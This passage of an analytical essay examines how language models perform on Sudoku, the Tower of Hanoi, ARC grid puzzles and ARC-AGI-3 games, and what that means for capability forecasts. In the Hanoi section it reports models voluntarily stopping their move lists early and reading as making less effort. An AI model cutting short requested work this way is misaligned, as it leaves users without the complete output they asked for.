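| Writes a program that solves ordinary grids | Seely and colleagues treat this as straightforward | By May 2025, probably years earlier |
| Solves most 4 by 4 puzzles in text | o3-mini, 11 of 15 | By May 2025 |
| Solves at least one ordinary 9 by 9 grid in text | o3-mini, probably 2 of 20 | By May 2025 |
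| Solves most ordinary 9 by 9 grids in text | GPT-5, 9 of 10 normal and hard grids but none of 5 easy ones | Perhaps August 2025, when GPT-5 came out |
| Solves at least one 9 by 9 variant in text | GPT-5 on Sudoku-Bench | By November 2025 |
| Solves most of Sudoku-Bench in text | GPT-5, 33 of 100 | Not by November 2025 |

Most of these dates are the latest possible, because they depend on when somebody ran and published a test. Seely and colleagues mention a 2023 study by J. Long in which language models reached human-level accuracy on ordinary Sudoku with structured prompts. If those grids were 9 by 9 and structured prompts are allowed, the date for ordinary grids would be two years earlier. The fourth date is the least certain, since it depends on 15 grids and on how one explains the five easy ones that GPT-5 got wrong.

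## The Tower of Hanoi and the 2025 dispute over reasoning collapse

The Tower of Hanoi has one standard starting position for each size, so its difficulty looks easier to specify than that of Sudoku, where forecasters must specify which grids they mean. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of n disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a stack and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Édouard Lucas posed the puzzle in 1883 with a legend about 64 golden disks, according to *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026).

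The standard solution is recursive, meaning it reduces the puzzle to smaller copies of itself. To move n disks, it moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, and then the smaller ones on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, T(1) = 1 and T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2^n − 1. *PRIME* (2026) includes the proof that no solution is shorter: the largest disk can't reach the third peg until all the others are on the spare peg, and afterwards they all have to move again.

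Three disks take seven moves. Each line below shows the three pegs, with the bottom disk on the left and 1 as the smallest disk:

```
start          3 2 1  |  -    |  -
move disk 1    3 2    |  -    |  1
move disk 2    3      |  2    |  1
move disk 1    3      |  2 1  |  -
move disk 3    -      |  2 1  |  3
move disk 1    1      |  2    |  3
move disk 2    1      |  -    |  3 2
move disk 1    -      |  -    |  3 2 1
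```

A simpler rule gives the same moves without recursion. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On even-numbered turns, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Each move is therefore easy to find from the current position, and nearly all the difficulty comes from the length of the solution. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575. At one move per second, 64 disks would take about 585 billion years.

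### What Apple's researchers tested

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to study reasoning models.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to the third peg | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
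| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

The team mainly compared models with and without reasoning, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on or off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools. It had to list every move, and a program then carried out the moves. Any legal solution counted, even if it was longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made the answer wrong.

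On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking almost always solved the 5-disk puzzle. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time but never solved it with 9. (A rate of 18.2% isn't possible with 25 answers, so the number counted must have been different. The researchers excluded answers that didn't follow the requested format.) The models without reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models on small puzzles and worse on medium ones, and they also scored zero on large ones.

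Two further results made the paper controversial. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, even though most were far from the token limit. When the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalize beyond a certain complexity, and that they are limited in exact computation. They suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that their puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the results as further evidence that even the newest reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond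 the kinds of problems in their training data.

### Which objections hold

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply went viral, and he later called it a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder. Some of its arguments are still correct, and each of these applies to a different part of the experiment.

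| Objection | Tower of Hanoi | River Crossing | The other two puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is too long for the output limit | True from 13 disks | No | No |
| The model chooses not to list every move | Sometimes true, but doesn't explain early wrong moves | Unlikely, since the lists are short | Unlikely |
| The puzzle has no solution | No | True from six pairs | No |
| The model can write a program that solves it | True in a small test | Not tested | Not tested |

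Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. At that rate, the list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, while the list for 13 disks takes about 82,000 and does not. The list for 8 disks takes only about 2,600, so the output limit can't explain why accuracy collapsed at 7 to 9 disks unless the model writes the list many times over.

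In an earlier version of his comment, Lawsen assumed that models rewrite their whole list of moves after every move. A model that did this would need about 20,000 tokens for 6 disks and 81,000 for 7, so it would reach the length limit almost exactly where the collapse began. Readers pointed out that models don't write this way on large puzzles, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. He also corrected the number of tokens per move, which the text had given as 5 although the formulas used 10. In the corrected version, he still argues that length limits explain the failures, but now mainly because models stop before they reach the limit.

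Apple's researchers revised their paper to remove all puzzles with more than 12 disks. A later study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), tested only the Tower of Hanoi. No answer was cut off with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and the study concludes that the token limit was not the main cause of failure.

Models do sometimes stop voluntarily. Lawsen quotes an answer from someone else's replication: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) similarly interprets the shorter chains of thought as a sign that the models implicitly recognized that they couldn't finish and made less effort. An answer that stops early is a failure if the forecast requires the model to produce the list, but it is poor evidence that the model couldn't have produced it. A tester could ask again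 and insist on every move.

However, an unfinished list is different from a wrong one. In Apple's results, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. Unless the checking program counted the end of an unfinished list as a wrong move, these models were making mistakes early in their lists.

The objection about River Crossing is right. The boat held three people in every puzzle with more than three pairs, and no solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that size, so every model was bound to fail those instances. Lawsen writes that models scored zero for correctly recognizing this, but he gives no example of a model that recognized it. Apple's revised paper drops the instances on the grounds that six or more pairs need a boat for four, which indirectly admits the error.

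The objection does not apply to the smaller puzzles. Accuracy on River Crossing mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves, and the first mistake came as early as the fourth move. In an attempt with two pairs that the Apple paper prints, Claude wrongly rejected three legal crossings and then missed a real violation in its final answer. It made these errors because it misapplied the rule about actors and agents, not because of length.

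Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but says he couldn't afford enough trials for a reliable figure. A correct function works for any number of disks, so the models could clearly produce a general method. They could have reproduced it from memory, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard example in programming textbooks.

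Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can carry out logical steps themselves, just as a teacher might ask students to integrate by hand when software could do it instantly. That is reasonable, but they add that a model that can't reliably execute steps in sequence is unlikely to write complex code. Lawsen's result, though small, suggests that a model can have one ability without the other, since the same model that fails to list 255 moves can write a program that lists 32,767.

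### The supplied algorithm

Apple's strongest argument against blaming length was that giving models the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. If a model fails only because it can't find the method, supplying the method should fix the problem. For the Tower of Hanoi, though, models probably already knew the method. In a printed attempt at the two-disk puzzle, Claude writes out, unprompted, the same recursive method that the researchers supplied. To follow that method in text, a model has to keep track of many unfinished subtasks, while the rule about the smallest disk requires only the current position and the last move.

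When critics raised the point about familiarity, the researchers cited Checker Jumping, which models have probably seen less often. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But that algorithm is a search that tries each possible move and goes back if it leads nowhere. A model following it still has to find the solution, so this result provides little evidence about whether models can execute a known series of steps.

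The researchers also checked whether random token choice caused the mistakes. They ran R1 at temperature zero, which removes that randomness, and its accuracy fell to zero at 8 disks instead of 9. Randomness was evidently not the only problem. But the standard puzzle has only one prompt for each size, so this test produced very few independent answers.

### How small errors add up

A collapse can look sudden even if the model's ability to make a single move stays the same. Suppose a model gets each move right with a fixed probability p. Its chance of solving n disks in the minimum number of moves is then p^(2^n − 1). For 10 disks, that chance is about 36% (0.999^1023) with 99.9% accuracy per move, and about 90% with 99.99% accuracy.

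| Accuracy per move | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 77% | 36% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 97% | 90% | practically 0 |
| 99.9999% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 35% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and therefore roughly squares the success rate. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time solves the puzzle 90% of the time with 10 disks, 66% with 12 and only 4% with 15. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, these results look like those of a model that can solve the puzzle up to a certain size and then can't.

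R1's 18.2% success rate on 8 disks corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, it would solve 9 disks about 3% of the time, and the chance that 25 attempts all fail would be more than 40%. So its drop to zero at 9 disks doesn't require a new kind of failure.

Lawsen objects to this type of calculation because it assumes that a model can't notice and correct its mistakes. The assumption holds for the final list, because the checking program counts every entry. But a model can correct a draft in its chain of thought, so p should be the accuracy after those corrections.

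A constant error rate doesn't explain everything in Apple's data. Claude sometimes got more than 100 moves right with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same point in both puzzles. Puzzle size seems to have affected how the model answered from the start, which is better evidence for the researchers' view than the collapse itself.

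### Measuring execution separately

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues argued that the dispute had mixed up planning (deciding what steps to take) and execution (carrying them out). In Apple's test, the models began with many correct moves, so they apparently had the right plan but failed to execute it.

The team designed a task that needs no plan, to isolate execution. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. The model receives some of the words, looks up their numbers and keeps a running sum. Each lookup and addition is one step. A program can generate new examples without limit.

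Even this was hard for models that answered without a chain of thought. Most got the first step right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in the first experiment, fell below 50% within 15 one-word turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined, which a constant error rate can't explain.

Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model's own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. They tested this by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect on that turn when the history had no errors, but errors still made them less accurate. Errors in the history didn't affect Qwen's reasoning models. The researchers suggest that this is because training for correct results makes a model less likely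 to continue the pattern in the conversation, or because discarding the reasoning from earlier turns helps.

In Apple's scoring, imitation of earlier mistakes can't cause the first wrong move in the final list, because that list contains no earlier mistakes. But if the chain of thought contains failed drafts, the model could imitate those. Apple found that Claude often fixated on an early wrong solution when reasoning about large puzzles, which may be a related problem.

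The team then measured how many steps a model could execute in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. The formula for the length H at which a model still has a success rate of s is

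H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely show in a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer, which is what the paper's title refers to. For forecasters, this means the number of disks a model can manage may jump within one model generation, even though its accuracy per move hardly changes.

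GPT-5's 2,176 steps on the running sum are more than the 2,047 moves needed for 11 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but they don't show that it can solve 11 disks. A model can add the numbers in groups, which the paper notes as a weakness of the task, whereas each Hanoi position depends on the move before it.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported a complete solution for 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, with no access to tools. At 10 tokens per move, the full list of moves would take more than 10 million tokens, too many for a single answer.

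MAKER instead asks for one move at a time. Each call to the model receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and has to return the next move and the resulting position. The next call sees only that result, not the thousands of moves before it. The system takes the calls through three stages:

1. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.
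2. It counts the remaining answers as votes and keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
3. It accepts that answer and moves on to the next step.

If a model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the chance that the right answer first gets k votes ahead is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.999, requiring a lead of one vote means accepting the first answer, and the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 steps is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises that chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times less likely, so the lead needed grows very slowly with the length of the task.

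The method depends on the small steps, because if each call had to produce the whole list, almost every answer would contain a mistake and there would be no correct answer to vote for. That probably also helps explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on the final sum hardly improved their models' results.

Voting also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, GPT-4.1-mini ran twice and got no step wrong both times. In the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. A few such steps with a higher error rate could have ruined the solution, so the formula is somewhat optimistic.

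Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. A single move in a large puzzle is apparently no harder than one in a small puzzle, at least when the model is given the position and the strategy again for each move. Claude's early mistakes with 12 disks must therefore have something to do with writing the whole solution in one answer, perhaps because the text keeps growing or because the model tries to keep it short.

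MAKER's result shows that a system built on language models can carry out long exact procedures. This doesn't contradict Apple's measurements, which concerned a model working alone in a single answer. In MAKER, people had already divided the task into steps and chosen a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The model only had to apply the strategy, though it did so far more than the 100 times that Taelin thought a dedicated person could manage in A::B. A forecast that "GPT-4.1-mini will solve 20 disks" would therefore be true if it meant the whole system, but would have almost no chance of being true if it meant the model alone.

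### How many disks in 2026

It is unclear how many disks the leading models of 2026 can handle in one answer. If GPT-5 were as accurate on the Tower of Hanoi as on the running sum, it would solve the puzzle about 90% of the time with 10 disks and about 66% of the time with 12. These figures are guesses, and newer models may well do better.

Each extra disk doubles the length of the list of moves, so a model with an output limit of 100,000 tokens has room for 13 disks but not for 14, however accurate it is. Forecasting whether a model will solve 15 disks in a single answer therefore mostly means forecasting its output limit.

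The number of disks is even less informative when a model has a code interpreter. In June 2025, models could write a program that solves the puzzle, and running it for 15 disks takes a fraction of a second. The only remaining limit is the time and space needed to print the moves.

Some tests from 2026 avoid this problem by separating the number of disks from the length of the answer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests only the first 30 moves of a 10-disk puzzle. It supplies a method and shuffles the disk labels so that a model can't recite a familiar list. *LEAD* (2026) starts from a position in the middle of the puzzle, and *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a prompt in which both the starting position and the goal can vary. A forecaster interested in how well models carry out long procedures could combine these ideas and ask for the next 1,000 moves from a random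 position in a 20-disk puzzle. The answer would take about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit in Apple's test.

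## ARC grid puzzles: many attempts and the program around the model

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver knows the rules and has to follow them without error, but in an ARC task the solver first has to find the rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out what turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and does the same to a new grid. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published these tasks in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test how well a system handles problems it could not prepare for. They are only partly algorithmic puzzles, because applying the rule is mechanical but no known procedure reliably finds it.

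A typical task has three example pairs, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten possible colours. This simplified one has two pairs. The digits stand for colours and the dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1           Example 2           New grid
1 . .     . . 1     . 5 .     . 5 .     3 . .
2 . .  >  . . 2     5 5 .  >  . 5 5     . . .  >  ?
1 . .     . . 1     . 5 .     . 5 .     . 4 .
```

Mirroring each grid from left to right fits both examples, but so does rotating it by 180 degrees. The first rule puts the 3 in the top right corner of the new grid, and the second puts it in the bottom right corner. A proper ARC task should have only one reasonable answer, but solvers still get two guesses for each new grid, so someone unsure which of two rules is right can try both.

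People find most of the tasks easy. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, report that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. They also cite a study in which 99% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one of ten online workers. That score combines ten people's results, so it can't be compared with one person's or one model's score. GPT-3 solved none of the public tasks when researchers simply showed them to it.

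### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

In June 2024, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt announced that he had reached 50% on public ARC tasks with GPT-4o. He didn't ask the model for the finished grid. He asked it for computer programs that might express the rule. A trader in a Manifold market, *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*, described the details of the code, which worked roughly like this:

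1. A script writes out the grids as text in several formats and adds detailed instructions. It treats tasks in which the grid keeps its size differently from those in which the size changes.
2. GPT-4o writes thousands of Python programs for each task.
3. The script runs every program on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs.
4. It picks the 12 most promising programs, shows GPT-4o where their results differ from the right ones, and asks for corrections. This round produces another 3,000 programs.
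5. It selects programs by how well they do on the examples, runs them on the new grid and submits the results as its guesses.

Greenblatt reported a total of around 8,000 programs per task, which probably includes the revisions. In the simplified task above, step 3 would reject a program that moves everything two cells to the right, because it would reproduce the first example but not the second. The mirroring and turning programs would both pass step 3.

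Step 3 is the reason to ask for programs. A script can check a proposed rule against the examples, which every solver gets, while checking a proposed grid requires knowing the answer.

Chollet and Knoop run ARC Prize, a competition with a public leaderboard. It gave these scores at the end of 2024:

| System | 400 public tasks | 100 semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 9% | 5% |
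| GPT-4o in Greenblatt's program | 42% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked directly | 21% | 14% |
| o1-preview, asked directly | 21% | 18% |

ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private tasks, but sends them to the companies whose models it tests. The direct scores come from one answer per grid, although the rules allow two. A second independent answer could at most double these scores, so GPT-4o would still have scored far below 42%.

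The leaderboard score is also lower than the 50% Greenblatt announced. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), his verified run used 2,048 programs per task. His accuracy grew by about the same amount each time the number of programs doubled, and ARC Prize estimates that reaching 85% would take around 100 million programs per task. That is 15.6 doublings from 2,048, so each would add about 2.7 percentage points. Going from 2,048 to 8,000 programs is about two doublings, which would raise the verified score from 42% to about 47%. The number of guesses may explain some of the remaining gap, because ARC Prize's chart of his results shows "top 3" accuracy, which presumably means three guesses instead of two.

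### Did GPT-4o solve the tasks?

Under its description, the Manifold market would resolve "yes" if anyone publicly demonstrated GPT-4 or Claude Opus "solving at least 50% of the ARC questions in 2024". The threshold in the title was more than 50%, so Greenblatt's score of 50% met the description but not the title. One trader thought Greenblatt needed one more point, and another thought the question was already settled.

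They argued much longer about the word "solving". The trader who described the code was impressed by it but said that it didn't count. He argued that the question mentioned only the models and that most people would take it to mean giving GPT-4 the tasks and seeing whether half its answers were right. He thought the strategy came from Greenblatt, who had decided how to write the prompts, how many programs to request and how to choose among them. The script would fail if the grids were heptagons, he said, and only a human could adapt it.

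Another trader replied that the script and the model together achieved something neither could have achieved alone. He thought that perhaps no script people could currently write would reach 50% by itself.

Both sides overstated their case. All ARC grids are rectangular, so a failure on heptagons would not affect the score. But Chollet and colleagues report that the entries to a 2020 competition, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations without a language model, could together solve 49% of the private tasks, and that the best single entry of this kind reached 40%. A score in the forties was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o could reason about new problems. Still, Greenblatt's script depended on GPT-4o, which wrote every program the script tested.

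The sceptical trader would have accepted several kinds of help: grids written as text, very detailed instructions, different prompts for different kinds of puzzles, and repeated tries in which a prompt explains the model's mistakes. These make up most of Greenblatt's method. The trader rejected the automatic selection of the best programs, even though it uses only the examples in the task. His condition could have been the basis for a clear forecast, but the market's description didn't include it.

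The market's creator said he was following ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which accepts such hybrids. He had apparently said so before, and some people had traded on that basis. Others wanted him to void the market because people had been betting on different questions. At one point traders put the chance of a "yes" at 28%. Greenblatt's entry stayed at 42% on the leaderboard, so it fell short by the creator's standard even if hybrids counted. The leading entry, by Jeremy Berman, reached 58.5% on the public tasks, but it could count only if it used GPT-4 or Opus.

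### When extra attempts help

Greenblatt's method depends on two conditions. GPT-4o must have some chance of writing a correct program for the task, and the script must be able to recognise one. If the single-attempt success rate p is zero on a task, the task stays unsolved however many attempts are allowed. On every other task, the chance of at least one success approaches 100%. With enough attempts, the score therefore approaches the share of tasks on which p is above zero. Three models can all average 50% on the first attempt and then go separate ways:

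| Success rates on the tasks | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 99.9% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 99% on half, 1% on the other half | 50% | 55% | 82% | practically 100% |
| 100% on half, 0% on the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These figures assume a perfect checker. A forecaster can work out which row applies from a few repeated runs on the same tasks, but not from the average score alone.

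Differences in p between tasks may also explain why Greenblatt's gains per doubling were steady. With k attempts, a model will probably solve the tasks where p is above 1/k and fail most of those where p is far below it. If the tasks are spread evenly between success rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, each doubling of k lets the model solve about the same number of new tasks.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in other fields. On SWE-bench Lite, a test in which models repair faults in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one sample and 56% with 250. The best single-sample result by any system at the time was 43%. If every fault had been equally hard, 250 samples would have fixed practically all of them, so the ones that remained must have been much harder for this model. After 250 failures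 in a row on a fault, the chance that a single sample fixes it is probably below about 1.2%. Brown and colleagues also note that extra samples directly improve results where a program can verify the answers, as in coding and formal proofs.

Repeated runs overlap heavily in mathematics too. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs, with 4 solved in both, for a total of 8. If all 48 had been equally hard, the runs would have shared fewer than one on average. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of the problems tested, but only one that no other tested system had solved. ChatGPT Agent added 14 such problems in 16 runs. Only ChatGPT Agent had web search,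 which probably raised p above zero on some problems where more attempts without it would not have helped.

### One success in eleven

A model may also find the right answer without anyone being able to tell. In 2026 Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten extra times on FrontierMath's Tier 4 (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*), and in one run it solved a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki that no model had solved before. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, produced with the help of Claude Code, compares eleven runs, of which only that one was correct.

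The answer is a single large integer, which the successful run presented as "our best guess", without full confidence. The other runs also expressed uncertainty, so the model's stated confidence would not have identified the right answer. Voting would have failed too, because two runs gave zero and only one gave the correct answer. Three others gave rough estimates 6.4 to 6.8% too high. Epoch AI could recognise the correct answer only because Naskręcki had already solved the problem. A mathematician with a new problem of this kind would have had eleven answers and no easy way to choose between them.

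One success in eleven also gives a poor estimate of p, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 41%. Naskręcki's problem attracted attention because a run had succeeded, so the observed 9% is more likely to be too high than too low. Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem* (2026) quotes Naskręcki, who thinks the result shows how fragile the model's reasoning still is, but says that in his experience such "early birds" precede a radical improvement in later models. If he is right, forecasters can treat rare successes as early signs of improvement, even when they are too rare to help users.

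### Does training add abilities or raise p?

His idea depends on what training changes between one model and the next. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This could teach the model new methods, or make it use methods it already used occasionally more often.

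*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, argues for the second view. The base model could already produce the reasoning that models trained with reinforcement learning produced. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular training methods gave similar results, and all fell far short of the base model's full potential. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

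Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of puzzles it can solve with many attempts. Suppose a model solves puzzle A 30% of the time and puzzle B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 200 attempts and a checker, the old model would almost certainly solve both puzzles, while the new one would solve only A.

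If Yue and colleagues are right, forecasters could run today's base model thousands of times to see which puzzles it might solve reliably after the next round of reinforcement learning. Their view conflicts with the statistical framework cited in the first section, under which pass@k sets no limit on what a model can do after further training.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends the first view for training that follows a curriculum, meaning an ordered series of problems. The order could matter because if a model fails every attempt at a problem, all the attempts get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. Easier problems of the same kind give the model some successes to learn from, which may raise p on the hard problem until the model solves it too.

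Part of this dispute is about how small p can be before it counts as zero. In principle, a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so "the base model could already have produced this" is almost always true. Random guessing can also succeed if enough attempts are allowed. A random grid solves Jessica Taylor's 3 by 3 stone puzzle about once in 14,000 tries, so 100,000 random grids and a program to check them would solve it more than 99.9% of the time. Anyone claiming that a model already had an ability needs to say how many attempts they are allowing, and preferably compare the result with guessing.

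Developers may be able to raise p by spending more on training for ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of its test, describes how a developer could generate millions of ARC-like tasks, have a model solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions, on purpose or not. Its evidence includes a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

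### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces pairs of grids with small games on a 64 by 64 grid. The model gets no instructions and has to discover both the controls and the goal by playing. If a typical human tester finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is essentially

(h / a)²,

with a cap for models that beat the human. Needing twice as many actions gives 25%. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times as many as the human median. A total of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model finished 60% of the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can consider and reject a hundred plans before each move without losing points.

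At the test's release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
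| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it uses compaction, which replaces older material in long conversations with a compressed version. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 points at "high".

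OpenAI had complained about the first harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time, and that Sol could no longer see its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra suggest the same effect.

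ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the release, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without it. People had built strategies into the harness that worked in some games but didn't help in others.

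The Provider Adapter keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it. Unlike Greenblatt's script, it doesn't generate thousands of candidates and select among them, and it contains no strategy for the games. For a forecast about what Astra can do for its users, 99.9% seems the fairer figure, because OpenAI uses the same features in its own products. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it gives everyone the same minimal interface.

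Comparing scores from the two harnesses is meaningless, but many people did it. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

The leaderboard rules also changed while forecasts could have been open. In its April paper, the foundation said that the official leaderboard would not use a harness, apart from one common prompt for all models. In September it said it would report results both with and without a harness. A forecast that "a model will pass 90% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in 2026" would have come true or stayed open depending on which of these results its author meant.

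Models may keep taking on work that once needed an outside script. According to the April paper, the chain of thought began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. In a third set-up, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find paths, plan fights and predict the guards' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. In 2024, Greenblatt had to supply the loop of writing, testing and revising programs.

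### Two solved problems, or five

Chollet and colleagues argued in 2024 that a score no longer belongs to a method alone, because any method that searches can do better with more computing. It belongs to a method and a budget. The tests differ greatly in what they allow:

| Test | Attempts | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize 2024, main competition | Two guesses per grid | One graphics processor for 12 hours, worth about $10 |
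| ARC Prize 2024, public leaderboard | Two guesses per grid | Up to $10,000 |
| ARC Prize 2025, main competition | Set per task by the rules | Four graphics processors for 12 hours |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Four runs per problem | One million output tokens per run |
| FrontierMath Erdős | One run per problem | $300 and 72 hours |

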